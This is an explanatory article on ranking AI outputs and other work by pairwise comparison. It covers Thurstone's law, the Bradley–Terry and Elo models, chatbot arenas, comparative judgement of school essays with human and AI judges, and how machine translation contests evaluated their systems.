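# Ranking AI outputs by comparison when there is no standard to score them against

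## How choices between two outputs become a ranking

Pairwise comparison ranks things by repeatedly asking a judge which of two is better. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s to measure qualities that instruments can't, such as the excellence of handwriting or the seriousness of an offence. AI researchers now use it to rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie, and a statistical model turns many picks into one number per system. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed chatbots. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) says that such arenas replace fixed answer keys with head-to-head contests, at a time when the leading models score close to the maximum on popular tests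 that have keys.

### Tasks with no answer key

A reference answer is one that people already know to be correct or good. Anyone can mark a pupil's answer to 17 times 24 by checking it against the reference answer, 408. But suppose a man asks whether he should lend his brother a large sum of money. One letter advises him to lend only what he could bear to lose and to put the terms in writing. Another advises him to refuse, but to offer to go through the debts with his brother. There is no reference answer to check either letter against. Waiting to see the outcome doesn't help much, since the brother may repay for reasons unrelated to the advice, and nobody sees what the other letter would have led to.

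A reader could still give each letter an absolute score, a judgement of one output on its own, say 7 out of 10, but readers mean different things by 7. The psychologist Louis Thurstone made this point about handwriting in a 1952 lecture. He wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that someone asked how good a single specimen is has to put a degree of excellence into words, and people "vary tremendously in their use of superlatives". Asking which of two specimens is better avoids the need for those words, so a generous reader and a harsh one can give the same answer. They don't have to agree on a standard, though comparing doesn't give them one. Whether people find comparing easier than marking is a question for experiment, and schools have tested it on essays.

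### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The theory behind the method goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone noticed that the same person, comparing the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always choose the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes on the judge varies around a usual value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression on each occasion. This variation often reverses the order of two specimens that are close in quality, but rarely reverses the order of two that are far apart. The share of choices that goes to one specimen is therefore a clue to how far apart the two are in quality.

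In its full form the law reads

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much impressions of each item vary. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together. The remaining term, x₁₂, is the share of judges who prefer the first item, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve.

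Thurstone set out five cases, each simpler than the last because it assumes more. The fifth assumes that the scatter is equal for all items and the correlation is zero, which gives S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂. If two thirds of readers prefer the first letter of advice, x₁₂ is 0.43 and the letters lie 0.61 units apart, where one unit is the scatter of a single letter's impressions. The second case matters for anything that works like a public vote, because it moves from one judge looking many times to many judges looking once. Thurstone thought this step was safe for practical purposes as long as the group "is not split in some curious way".

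### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

Most AI rankings use a close relative of Thurstone's fifth case. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, a history that Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, recounts briefly. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single positive number, its strength π, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

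P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A competitor with twice the strength of another wins two times in three.

Strengths multiply, which makes them awkward to read in a long table, so most leaderboards convert them to the Elo scale familiar from chess. The rating is R = 400 × log₁₀ π. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula above by π_A and writing d for the rating gap R_A − R_B gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

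| Gap d | 10^(−d/400) | Chance that the higher-rated system wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.989 | 50.3% |
| 100 points | 0.562 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 0.100 | 90.9% |

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 2 points is close to a coin toss, with the higher-rated side winning about 50.3% of the time. Telling that apart from 50% by a direct count, at the usual 95% confidence, would take roughly 116,000 votes that name a winner, all between that one pair.

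The standard running version of Elo updates ratings after each result, so the final ratings can depend on the order of the results. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on questions about scientific literature, avoids this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. It counts half of the tied votes as wins for one side and half for the other. Arena's leaderboard is also based on the Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*.

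### A ranking of three systems

Suppose judges compare three chatbots, A, B and C, with 30 decisive votes for each pair.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

The aim is to find the three strengths that make these votes most probable. No formula gives them directly, but Newman describes a short rule that gets closer to them with each repetition. Every strength starts at 1, and the systems are then updated one at a time. The first step is to multiply a system's wins over each opponent by that opponent's strength, divide by the pair's combined strength, and add up the results for all opponents. The second is to divide its losses to each opponent by the pair's combined strength and add those up. The system's new strength is the first sum divided by the second.

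For A, the first sum is 20 × ½ + 24 × ½ = 22 and the second is 10/2 + 6/2 = 8, so A's strength becomes 22/8 = 2.75. B's sums use A's new strength. The first is 10 × 2.75/3.75 + 20 × ½ = 17.33 and the second is 20/3.75 + 10/2 = 10.33, so B's strength becomes 17.33/10.33 = 1.68. The same steps give C a strength of 0.77. Dividing all three strengths by their geometric mean, 1.53, brings that mean back to 1, and the next round repeats these steps with the rescaled strengths.

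| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 2.03 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| After round 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The strengths have stopped changing. A has twice B's strength, so it should beat B in two thirds of their votes, which is 20 out of 30. It has four times C's strength, so it should beat C in four fifths, which is 24 out of 30. These votes fit the formula exactly. With real votes, the predictions for individual pairs are somewhat off, but the fit still makes each system's predicted total of wins equal its actual total.

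The model can also predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. Without any comparisons of A with C, the other two pairs would still imply odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 that A beats C. Thurstone's bell curve, given the same two pairs, predicts 80.6% for A over C where Bradley–Terry predicts 80%, so the choice between the two formulas matters little here. But estimating every system's strength on one scale requires a chain of wins from each system to every other. A system that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite strength, and two groups of systems that never meet have no common scale.

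### The missing zero point

Strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5 become Elo ratings of 120, 0 and −120. Negative ratings look odd, so leaderboard operators add a constant to every rating. This doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the gap between two ratings, and (R_A + c) − (R_B + c) = R_A − R_B for any c. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the votes determine the ratings only up to an additive constant, which the analyst has to set by convention.

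Conventions differ. *RSI Arena* (2026) puts the average model at 1000. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres its scale on 1500, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks models by how well they play games, puts the weakest model at 0. The three chatbots would look like this:

| | Average at 1000 | Centre at 1500 | Weakest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1120 | 1620 | 241 |
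| B | 1000 | 1500 | 120 |
| C | 880 | 1380 | 0 |

Every column predicts the same votes. A convention can also make a system's rating change when the system itself has not. If a fourth chatbot joins with a strength of 8, and the average stays at 1000, A drops from 1120 to 1030 even though its answers are no worse. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* deals with this by tying later ratings to the fixed average rating of a set of older models that have not changed. This steadies the ratings, but they still measure only distance from the older models, not how good those models were.

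Two pairs of chatbots can get the same ratings even if both chatbots in one pair are good enough to use and both in the other are far from it. Suppose that answers have a true quality from 0 to 100, that 70 is good enough to use, and that ten points of quality are worth 100 points of Elo. If two chatbots whose answers are worth 20 and 30 meet in a thousand decisive votes, the better one wins about 640 of them. The result is the same for two chatbots whose answers are worth 80 and 90. With the average set at 1000, each pair gets ratings of 950 and 1050. More votes would only measure the 100-point gap more precisely. Comparing all four chatbots with one another would show that the second pair is far better, since an 80 would beat a 30 about 95% of the time, but it still wouldn't show whether any of them reaches 70.

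Fixing the scale requires information from outside the ordinary comparisons. One way to supply it is an anchor, a fixed item of known or agreed quality placed among the items being compared. If an answer worth exactly 70 took part in the votes above, the 30 would beat it 9% of the time and the 80 would beat it 64% of the time. But someone must first decide that the anchor is worth 70, which is an absolute judgement. The robot contest of Tiwary and colleagues, in which language models design robots that fight in a physics simulator, also includes an absolute test. Each robot must get through a best-of-three against a passive 342 kg plastic block before it can enter the tournament. Voters on Arena can reject both answers, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats such a vote as a sign that neither answer reached the voter's own threshold.

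In 1952 Thurstone described an experiment, then in progress, that was meant to solve this problem for birthday presents. His team asked several hundred people to choose between single gifts, and also to choose between gifts A and B together and gift C alone. The second kind of choice makes it possible to find a zero, because a constant added to every gift's value is counted twice for the pair and once for the single gift, so it doesn't cancel. The method requires the value of a pair to be the sum of the two items' values. This is roughly true of presents, but it is hard to say what two mediocre letters of advice are worth together.

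### What the model takes for granted

The formula assumes that the quality of all the items lies on a single scale. Thurstone (1929) wrote in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* that asking judges to arrange landscape paintings by merit already presupposes this, "no matter how much the judges might object". Because of this assumption, the Bradley–Terry model can describe a hundred systems with 99 numbers, instead of a separate win rate for each of their 4,950 pairs.

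A single scale implies transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Bradley–Terry needs a stricter version, in which A's win rate over C is at least as high as both A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C. Rock-paper-scissors violates both conditions, and so can the combined choices of people who are each consistent. Suppose thirty readers compare three letters of advice. Ten prefer A to B to C, ten prefer B to C to A, and ten prefer C to A to B. A then beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and C beats A by 20 to 10. Each letter has 30 wins in total, so the model gives all three the same strength and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. This is the voting paradox of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, and it is a clear example of the split that Thurstone hoped his groups would not have. *Multiple latent orderings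 better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model, treating its choices as a weighted mixture of several consistent orderings.

Real votes contain a little of this. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early open models in Chatbot Arena data (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy) whose win rates break even the weak form of transitivity. With few votes per pair, chance alone can produce such trios, so *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked at the whole pattern in 15,001 decisive Arena votes among 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The excess is statistically solid but small, and a single list of ratings loses very little by ignoring it.

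The single scale is less accurate for closely related models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it predicts results between unrelated models well. But Meta's Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, when their results against other models implied 60.3%. That is a gap of about 105 Elo points instead of 73. Thurstone's full law can account for this through r, the correlation between the impressions two models make, which Bradley–Terry leaves out. Sibling models share most of their habits, so the impressions they make probably rise and fall together. This would make r high and let a small difference in quality produce a lopsided vote. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so it matters mainly to a developer who wants to know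 how much better a new version is than the old one.

The model also assumes that votes are independent of one another and of the decision about which systems to pair. Two hundred votes from one person tell us less about voters' preferences than one vote each from two hundred people. In the 2024 Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times the variance that independent votes would show, and in a smaller release from 2025 they found 1.13 times. Some of the excess may come from the model fitting badly, but at 1.71, margins of error should be about 30% wider than the textbook ones.

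### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements agree, and validity is how far they track the quality that people want to measure. Judgements can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose 90 of 100 readers prefer the letter that tells the man to refuse his brother, because it is the warmer of the two, and another 100 readers split the same way a month later. The result is very reliable, but it may have almost no validity if the man needed a sound decision about money. Thurstone warned similarly that in attitude surveys a man's words and actions can agree perfectly and both be "dead wrong" as a guide to what he really thinks.

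Low reliability causes a different problem, because an even split can mean either that two answers are equally good or that the judges barely read them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* illustrates this with an experiment in which the right answer was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same true difference varied sixfold from person to person. Likewise, a 100-point gap between two chatbots might come from a modest difference between answers that voters read carefully, or from a large difference between answers that they skimmed.

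Reliability can be estimated from the votes alone, for instance by splitting the voters into two halves and checking whether both produce the same ranking. Validity has to be checked against something other than the votes, such as an answer key for arithmetic problems, and no answer key exists for letters of advice.

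## School essays: comparing instead of marking

Teachers normally mark an essay with a mark scheme, a document that describes what work at each level looks like. In comparative judgement, as schools call pairwise comparison, they instead look at two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model then turns their choices into scores. The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt brought the method into education in the 1990s, first trying it on short video clips of people taking an English speaking exam. British exam boards then used it to check whether their A levels, the exams that pupils take at 18, were of the same standard. In 2004 Pollitt gave a conference paper called *Let's stop marking exams*.

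### One story in a national assessment

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, began its national scheme in 2016 with 256 pupils at five schools. According to its *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales*, schools disliked the official assessment because they suspected that some local authorities were harsher than others and thought the criteria rewarded mechanical features of writing over freedom of expression.

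A nine-year-old girl, for example, writes a story by hand on an answer sheet her teacher has printed with her name, and the school scans and uploads it. Teachers then have a week for judging, according to No More Marking's *Assessing Primary Writing Guide, 2025-26*. They see her story next to another child's and choose the better one. Judges see each piece 20 times, according to No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias*. Schools can now give part of the judging to a language model. The default is 90%, so about 18 of the girl's 20 comparisons come from an AI and two from teachers. A statistical model combines all the decisions to give her story a score on a scale from about 300 to 700, without anyone having marked it.

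### Why comparing may be easier

Thurstone's argument about handwriting also applies to school marks. If a generous marker gives an average essay 30 out of 40 and a harsh one gives a better essay 27, the weaker essay ranks higher.

People also seem to be bad at placing things on a scale. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* gives the example that it is hard to rate how dark a shade of blue is from 1 to 10, but easy to tell which of two shades is darker. The psychologist Donald Laming went further and wrote that "there is no such thing as absolute judgement". On his view, a marker who gives an essay 27 is really comparing it with other essays.

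Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2005 to explain experiments in which people hear tones one at a time and try to identify each by its rank in loudness. People do this surprisingly badly, even with tones they can easily tell apart when comparing them directly, and their answers lean towards the previous tone. The model reproduces both results with the assumption that people have no lasting scale in memory and judge only the difference from the tone before. If marking works the same way, an essay's mark depends partly on which essay the marker read before it.

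But essays differ from tones in that one essay may have better ideas and another better sentences, and a judge has to keep both in mind while choosing. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, complain that researchers in this field treat the method's psychological basis superficially.

### The same essays, marked and compared

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher tested whether comparing essays leads to better decisions than marking them. They used 150 essays from a 2014 GCSE English exam, which pupils in England take at about 16. Sixteen examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, and 17 others had marked every essay out of 40. Benton and Gallacher checked how well each set of scores agreed with the pupils' results in English coursework and English literature.

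They also rebuilt the comparisons from the marks. For example, where a judge had compared essays 131 and 20, they looked up the marks one of the 17 examiners had given those two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. The rebuilt comparisons used the same pairs as the real ones but came from examiners who had never been asked to choose between two essays.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
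|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for severity | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two marks, adjusted for severity | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparing did better than a single mark, but the rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side apparently didn't improve the decisions. The benefit came from collecting many judgements of each essay and combining them statistically, which a school could also do with marks. Comparing produced judgements faster, at 1.75 minutes per essay instead of 7, but the whole exercise took about as long as marking every essay three times. It predicted the pupils' other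 results only about as well as marking every essay twice.

This is one study of one kind of essay, and the two groups of examiners weren't matched. The group that compared essays had experience marking this exam and the other group did not, which should have favoured comparing. The marking times are rough because the examiners estimated their own. Faster judging would also change the calculation. The judges here took 3.5 minutes per pair, but Benton and Gallacher mention a report of GCSE English judges who took 23 seconds, which for essays of this length would mean reading almost 3,000 words a minute.

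The magazine Tes reported a bigger advantage for comparison in another study, which had a co-author from No More Marking. A teacher and a senior moderator had a 70% chance of giving a piece the same grade under the official criteria for primary writing, compared with 88% under comparative judgement. But the 88% figure pools the decisions of many teachers, and Benton and Gallacher's results suggest that pooling accounts for much of the difference.

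### How many judgements a script needs

Researchers usually measure the reliability of these scores with a statistic called scale separation reliability. It is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from measurement error:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the standard deviation is 2 and the average squared error is 0.6, the reliability is (4 − 0.6)/4 = 0.85. More judgements make the errors smaller and so raise the reliability. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments and concluded that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing* (Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues,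 2020) reported average reliabilities between 0.85 and 0.91 for different year groups in the national primary scheme, from more than 55,000 pieces of writing.

A more direct check is to split the judges randomly into two halves and correlate the scales they produce. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) did this in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, using the original decisions from 101 judging sessions. The median correlation was 0.79, while the median from the formula was 0.91. Some of that gap is an artefact of each half of the judges supplying only half the data. A standard correction for this raises 0.79 to (2 × 0.79)/(1 + 0.79) = 0.88, but it was designed for tests made up of separate questions, so it is only approximate here.

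Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.8 on the formula and collecting ten comparisons per script. For 100 scripts, that means 1,000 comparisons, with each script appearing in 20 of them because every comparison involves two scripts. No More Marking also uses ten comparisons per script.

### Adaptive pairing and the inflated figure

Some early studies reported much higher reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Their software paired the essays adaptively, using earlier results to match essays of similar quality. Such comparisons are more informative. If one essay would beat another nine times in ten, comparing them yields only about a third as much statistical information as comparing two evenly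 matched essays (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

Adaptive pairing can exaggerate the differences between scripts. In an extreme case, 16 scripts are equally good and the judges decide by tossing coins. The software pairs the scripts at random for the first round, and after that it pairs first-round winners only with each other, and does the same with the losers. Only the eight first-round comparisons connect the two groups, and the winners won all of them. The model therefore puts the winners far above the losers, and no later result can correct it. This widens the spread of the scores and raises the reported reliability, even though the scripts are equally good. Less extreme forms of adaptive pairing have the same weakness. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that they can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random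 data.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then looked for the effect in real judgements of English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.70 with non-adaptive pairing. It was 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, which left no pairs to choose. The adaptive scores were no more valid, however, and the non-adaptive scores agreed slightly better with the marks of the Principal Examiner, who is in charge of marking the exam.

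Pollitt disputed the simulations in 2015 and published his own. Even if adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure, the ranking can still be right, and the final scores seem to change little with the method of pairing. A more practical answer to the inflation is to compare each new script with a reference set of scripts whose scores are already fixed. The software can still pick well-matched opponents, but a run of lucky wins can't push the scores on the scale further apart, because the reference scores stay fixed. Tests in simulation and in a real assessment suggest that this method needs fewer judgements and doesn't inflate the reliability figure.

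### What the judges reward

Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis have spent years checking comparative judgement against other measures, mostly in mathematics. In *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), they report that its scores correlate positively, and often highly, with marks for the same work, but generally only modestly with established tests of the same concepts. They attribute the modest correlations partly to the tests. Research mathematicians judged mathematical work reliably, but postgraduates who had not studied the subject since 16 did not. Numeracy predicted secondary pupils' scores, while writing ability did not. Both predicted primary pupils' scores, so some children may have gained from good writing in what was meant to be a mathematics task.

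Essay length might influence judges, since they can see it before reading. In Benton and Gallacher's data, very short essays did badly, but very long ones did no better than those of average length. The pattern was much the same for comparing and for marking. But these judges were experienced examiners, and people without that training might behave differently.

The evidence on handwriting is less reassuring. In an experiment described in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), volunteers copied out GCSE physical education exam scripts, changing one feature at a time in ways that should not have raised the mark. Ten judges then ranked the copies among other scripts. Clearer handwriting raised the mark by about 4.7 out of 60, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Leaving blanks in place of wrong answers lowered it by about 5.2. Better spelling and grammar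 made no detectable difference, and neither did removing crossings-out. But the experiment used only ten scripts for each feature, and it could easily have missed an effect of several marks for crossings-out.

No More Marking argues that with 20 judgements of each piece, the biases of different teachers cancel out. This works for the quirks of individual teachers, but if most teachers prefer neat handwriting, 20 judgements will repeat that preference. The company accepts that it can't rule this bias out, and it now lets judges switch to a typed transcript. Traditional marking can be biased too. In a 2018 study by the exam regulator Ofqual, one experienced examiner said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway."

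### Anchor scripts

To compare this year's pupils' writing with last year's, schemes mix anchors in with the new scripts. These anchors are scripts from earlier years or with known grades. In No More Marking's version, schools that run their own judging can link their results to the national scale by adding 12 anchor scripts that cover its range, according to a help text by the company's Chris Wheadon, reposted on Pearltrees' *Comparative judgement* page.

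Suppose three anchors have national scores of 400, 500 and 600, and the new judging puts them at −2, 0 and 2 on the model's own scale. One unit on that scale then equals 50 points, so a new story at 1 gets a score of 550. People have to set the grade boundaries separately. If the boundary for a grade is 520, the story earns that grade.

Exam boards have tried something similar with whole exams. *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (Gill, 2022) describes exercises in which examiners rank scripts from different exam sessions by quality, without seeing the marks. The aim is to set this year's grade boundaries at last year's standard. But the sessions have different questions, so examiners must decide whether a fair answer to a hard question is better than a good answer to an easy one.

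Old scripts with unusually poor handwriting or many blanks also make bad anchors, because judges will place them too low. In the example above, anchors placed half a unit too low would raise the new story from 550 to 575. Every other new script would rise too, and the year would look better than it was. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* recommends leaving out such scripts or checking that they are typical for their mark. Teachers could also come to recognise anchors that many schools use, and might then judge them from memory.

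### Trials with AI judges

No More Marking first asked language models to mark each piece of writing on its own. According to its *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, the marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' scores on other writing assessments, whereas human comparative judgement regularly reaches 0.7 or more. The company then had the models compare pieces instead.

The first trial, in early 2025, involved 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, whereas human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the time in the previous assessment of that year group. A much larger assessment that autumn covered about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI agreed with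 83% of 133,983 human decisions. Half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on the 300-to-700 scale, and only 324 involved a gap above 80 points. In history, where content matters as well as writing, agreement was 77%.

These figures come from a company that sells the service. The company also decided for itself who was right in the largest disagreements, and blamed the human judge in every case. One teacher did look again at her decision and admitted that poor handwriting had swayed her. The AI avoids that bias because it works from a typed transcript, but No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) acknowledges that the AI sometimes improves a child's writing while transcribing it, which can lead to the wrong decision.

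AI judges may also spread pupils' scores out less. In an assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds, almost half of the schools used AI judges. Both groups of schools had an average score of 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The company doesn't know why. The schools chose whether to use AI judges, so the pupils themselves may have differed.

Research outside the company gives comparison some support. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites evidence that language models score essays better by comparing them than by marking them one at a time. In another study it covers, attorneys put answers of different levels in almost perfect order by comparing them, but could barely order them using a list of criteria. On US law exams, though, an AI that used criteria to compare answers did no better than one that used the same criteria to mark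 them one at a time. Other researchers tested AI marking without comparison on 328 GCSE questions in five subjects. The best models agreed with the examiners' consensus more closely than the examiners agreed with each other.

Language models also have biases when they compare answers. *SoK* notes that they tend to favour longer answers and that the order in which they see two answers affects their choice. *LCES*, a 2025 essay-scoring method, deals with the order effect by asking the model about each pair twice, with the order swapped. Length bias is harder to correct this way, because the longer essay is longer in either position. Repeating the judgement, even with a different AI system, may not expose such a bias. In tests on 761 psychology essays, reported by the University of Cambridge, AI systems gave similar marks when they saw the same essay again, and their marks were much closer to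 one another's than to those of human markers. When an AI makes 18 of the 20 comparisons of a child's story, a bias of this kind would make the scores more reliable but less valid, and the teachers' two comparisons are too few to correct it.

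## Machine translation: a field that moved from ranking to scoring

Machine translation researchers have switched between scoring and comparing several times. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, a yearly contest in which research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts with their systems and people judge the results. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) traces the early history. In 2006 judges scored each translation on two five-point scales, one for fluency and one for adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning comes through. In 2007 they began ranking translations against one another, in the hope of better agreement. The contests kept ranking for about a decade, then returned to scoring, and in 2026 brought comparison back in a different form.

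### Five translations at a time

A judge in the 2016 contest saw one sentence from a news story, a professional translation of it, and up to five anonymous machine translations in random order. The judge ranked the machine translations from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of five translations gave ten pairwise comparisons. The judges came from the research groups that had entered the contest, and each team had to complete 100 batches of three rankings for every main system it submitted.

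*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that a batch took 5 minutes and 12 seconds on average, or about ten seconds per pair. When several systems produced the same translation, the organisers showed it once and applied the judgement to all of them, which brought the total to 569,287 comparisons. But ten pairs from one ranking carry less information than ten separate comparisons, because one careless reading can affect several pairs in the ranking.

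### Why the contests gave up ranking

Judges often disagreed about which translation was better. WMT measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of pairs on which two judges gave the same verdict, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Each verdict is a win for one translation, a win for the other, or a tie. If all three were equally common, P(E) would be 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

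| Average kappa | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different judges | 0.330 | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.405 | 0.357 |
| The same judge twice | 0.407 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.529 |

If P(E) is 1/3, the 2016 figures mean that two judges agreed on about 57% of pairs, and that a judge who saw the same pair again repeated the earlier verdict only about 69% of the time. Judges found it harder to agree when systems were close in quality. For Czech to English, kappa fell from 0.458 in 2015 to 0.244 in 2016, and Bojar and colleagues point out that this field included a group of very similar systems in terms of quality.

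Researchers also disagreed about how to turn the rankings into an overall order. Each judge saw only a few systems at a time, so counting wins was unfair to a system that happened to meet strong opponents. Suppose an average system beats strong rivals a third of the time and weak ones two thirds of the time. It wins 40 of 100 comparisons if 80 are against strong rivals, but 60 if 80 are against weak ones. Ondřej Bojar and three co-authors had reported this kind of bias at WMT in 2011.

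In 2007, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested averaging the ranks. From 2014 the contests used TrueSkill, a rating method from video gaming that accounts for the strength of opponents, as the Bradley–Terry model does. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) object that the final order comes from a statistical model and is harder to interpret than a plain average. TrueSkill also couldn't always separate the systems. In the 2016 English-to-German results, six systems shared places five to ten.

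A ranking also could not show how good the winner was. In a biomedical translation contest the same year, judges marked two translations "equal" whether both were good or both were bad, and the software did not record which.

### Scores from 0 to 100

In 2016 the organisers tried direct assessment alongside the official ranking. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw one machine translation next to a human reference translation. They used a sliding scale from 0 to 100 to rate how well the machine translation expressed the same meaning. They didn't need to know the original language and saw no competing translations.

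To screen the workers, the organisers hid damaged translations among the real ones, replacing some of the words with a random phrase. Of 1,307 workers, only 735 reliably gave the damaged versions lower scores, and the organisers discarded everyone else's ratings. Among those who passed, 98% showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for identical translations. This figure isn't comparable with kappa and comes from an easier test, because a worker's scores can vary a good deal from one occasion to the next without shifting significantly up or down overall.

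Some workers marked more harshly than others, so the organisers subtracted each worker's average from their scores and divided the result by that worker's standard deviation. A 70 from someone who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes (70 − 60)/20 = 0.5. An 85 from someone who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 also becomes (85 − 80)/10 = 0.5.

Across seven language pairs, the systems' average direct assessment scores correlated with the official ranking at between 0.92 and 0.997. But one very weak system can raise such a correlation. The highest figure was for Czech to English, where one of the six systems was far behind the rest under both methods, while the fourth and fifth systems changed places. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, estimated that direct assessment also took less judging time, about two and a half hours per system compared with about eight for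 ranking.

The scores also gave a rough idea of how good the winners were:

| Translation into English from | Winner's TrueSkill rating | Winner's average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.82 | 75.8 |
| Czech | 0.62 | 75.4 |
| Turkish | 0.82 | 57.1 |

The German and Turkish winners had the same rating, but workers scored the Turkish winner almost 19 points lower. Some of that gap may come from differences in the texts or the workers. In 2017 direct assessment became the official method.

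### Professional translators disagree with the crowd

Direct assessment became harder to trust as the systems improved. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated as well as a human, because bilingual crowd workers' scores showed no significant difference between its output and a professional translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questions this kind of evidence. The studies that supported using crowd workers had tested older systems, and workers who can spot a garbled sentence may not notice a subtle mistranslation in a fluent one. Workers who rate sentences in isolation also can't catch errors that only show up in context, such as a name that changes from one sentence to the next.

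Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to judge the top systems from the 2020 contest in two language pairs, with the whole document in view. Using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the translators marked each error and gave it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' and placed human translations clearly above machine ones. Some automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, also did better than the crowd workers.

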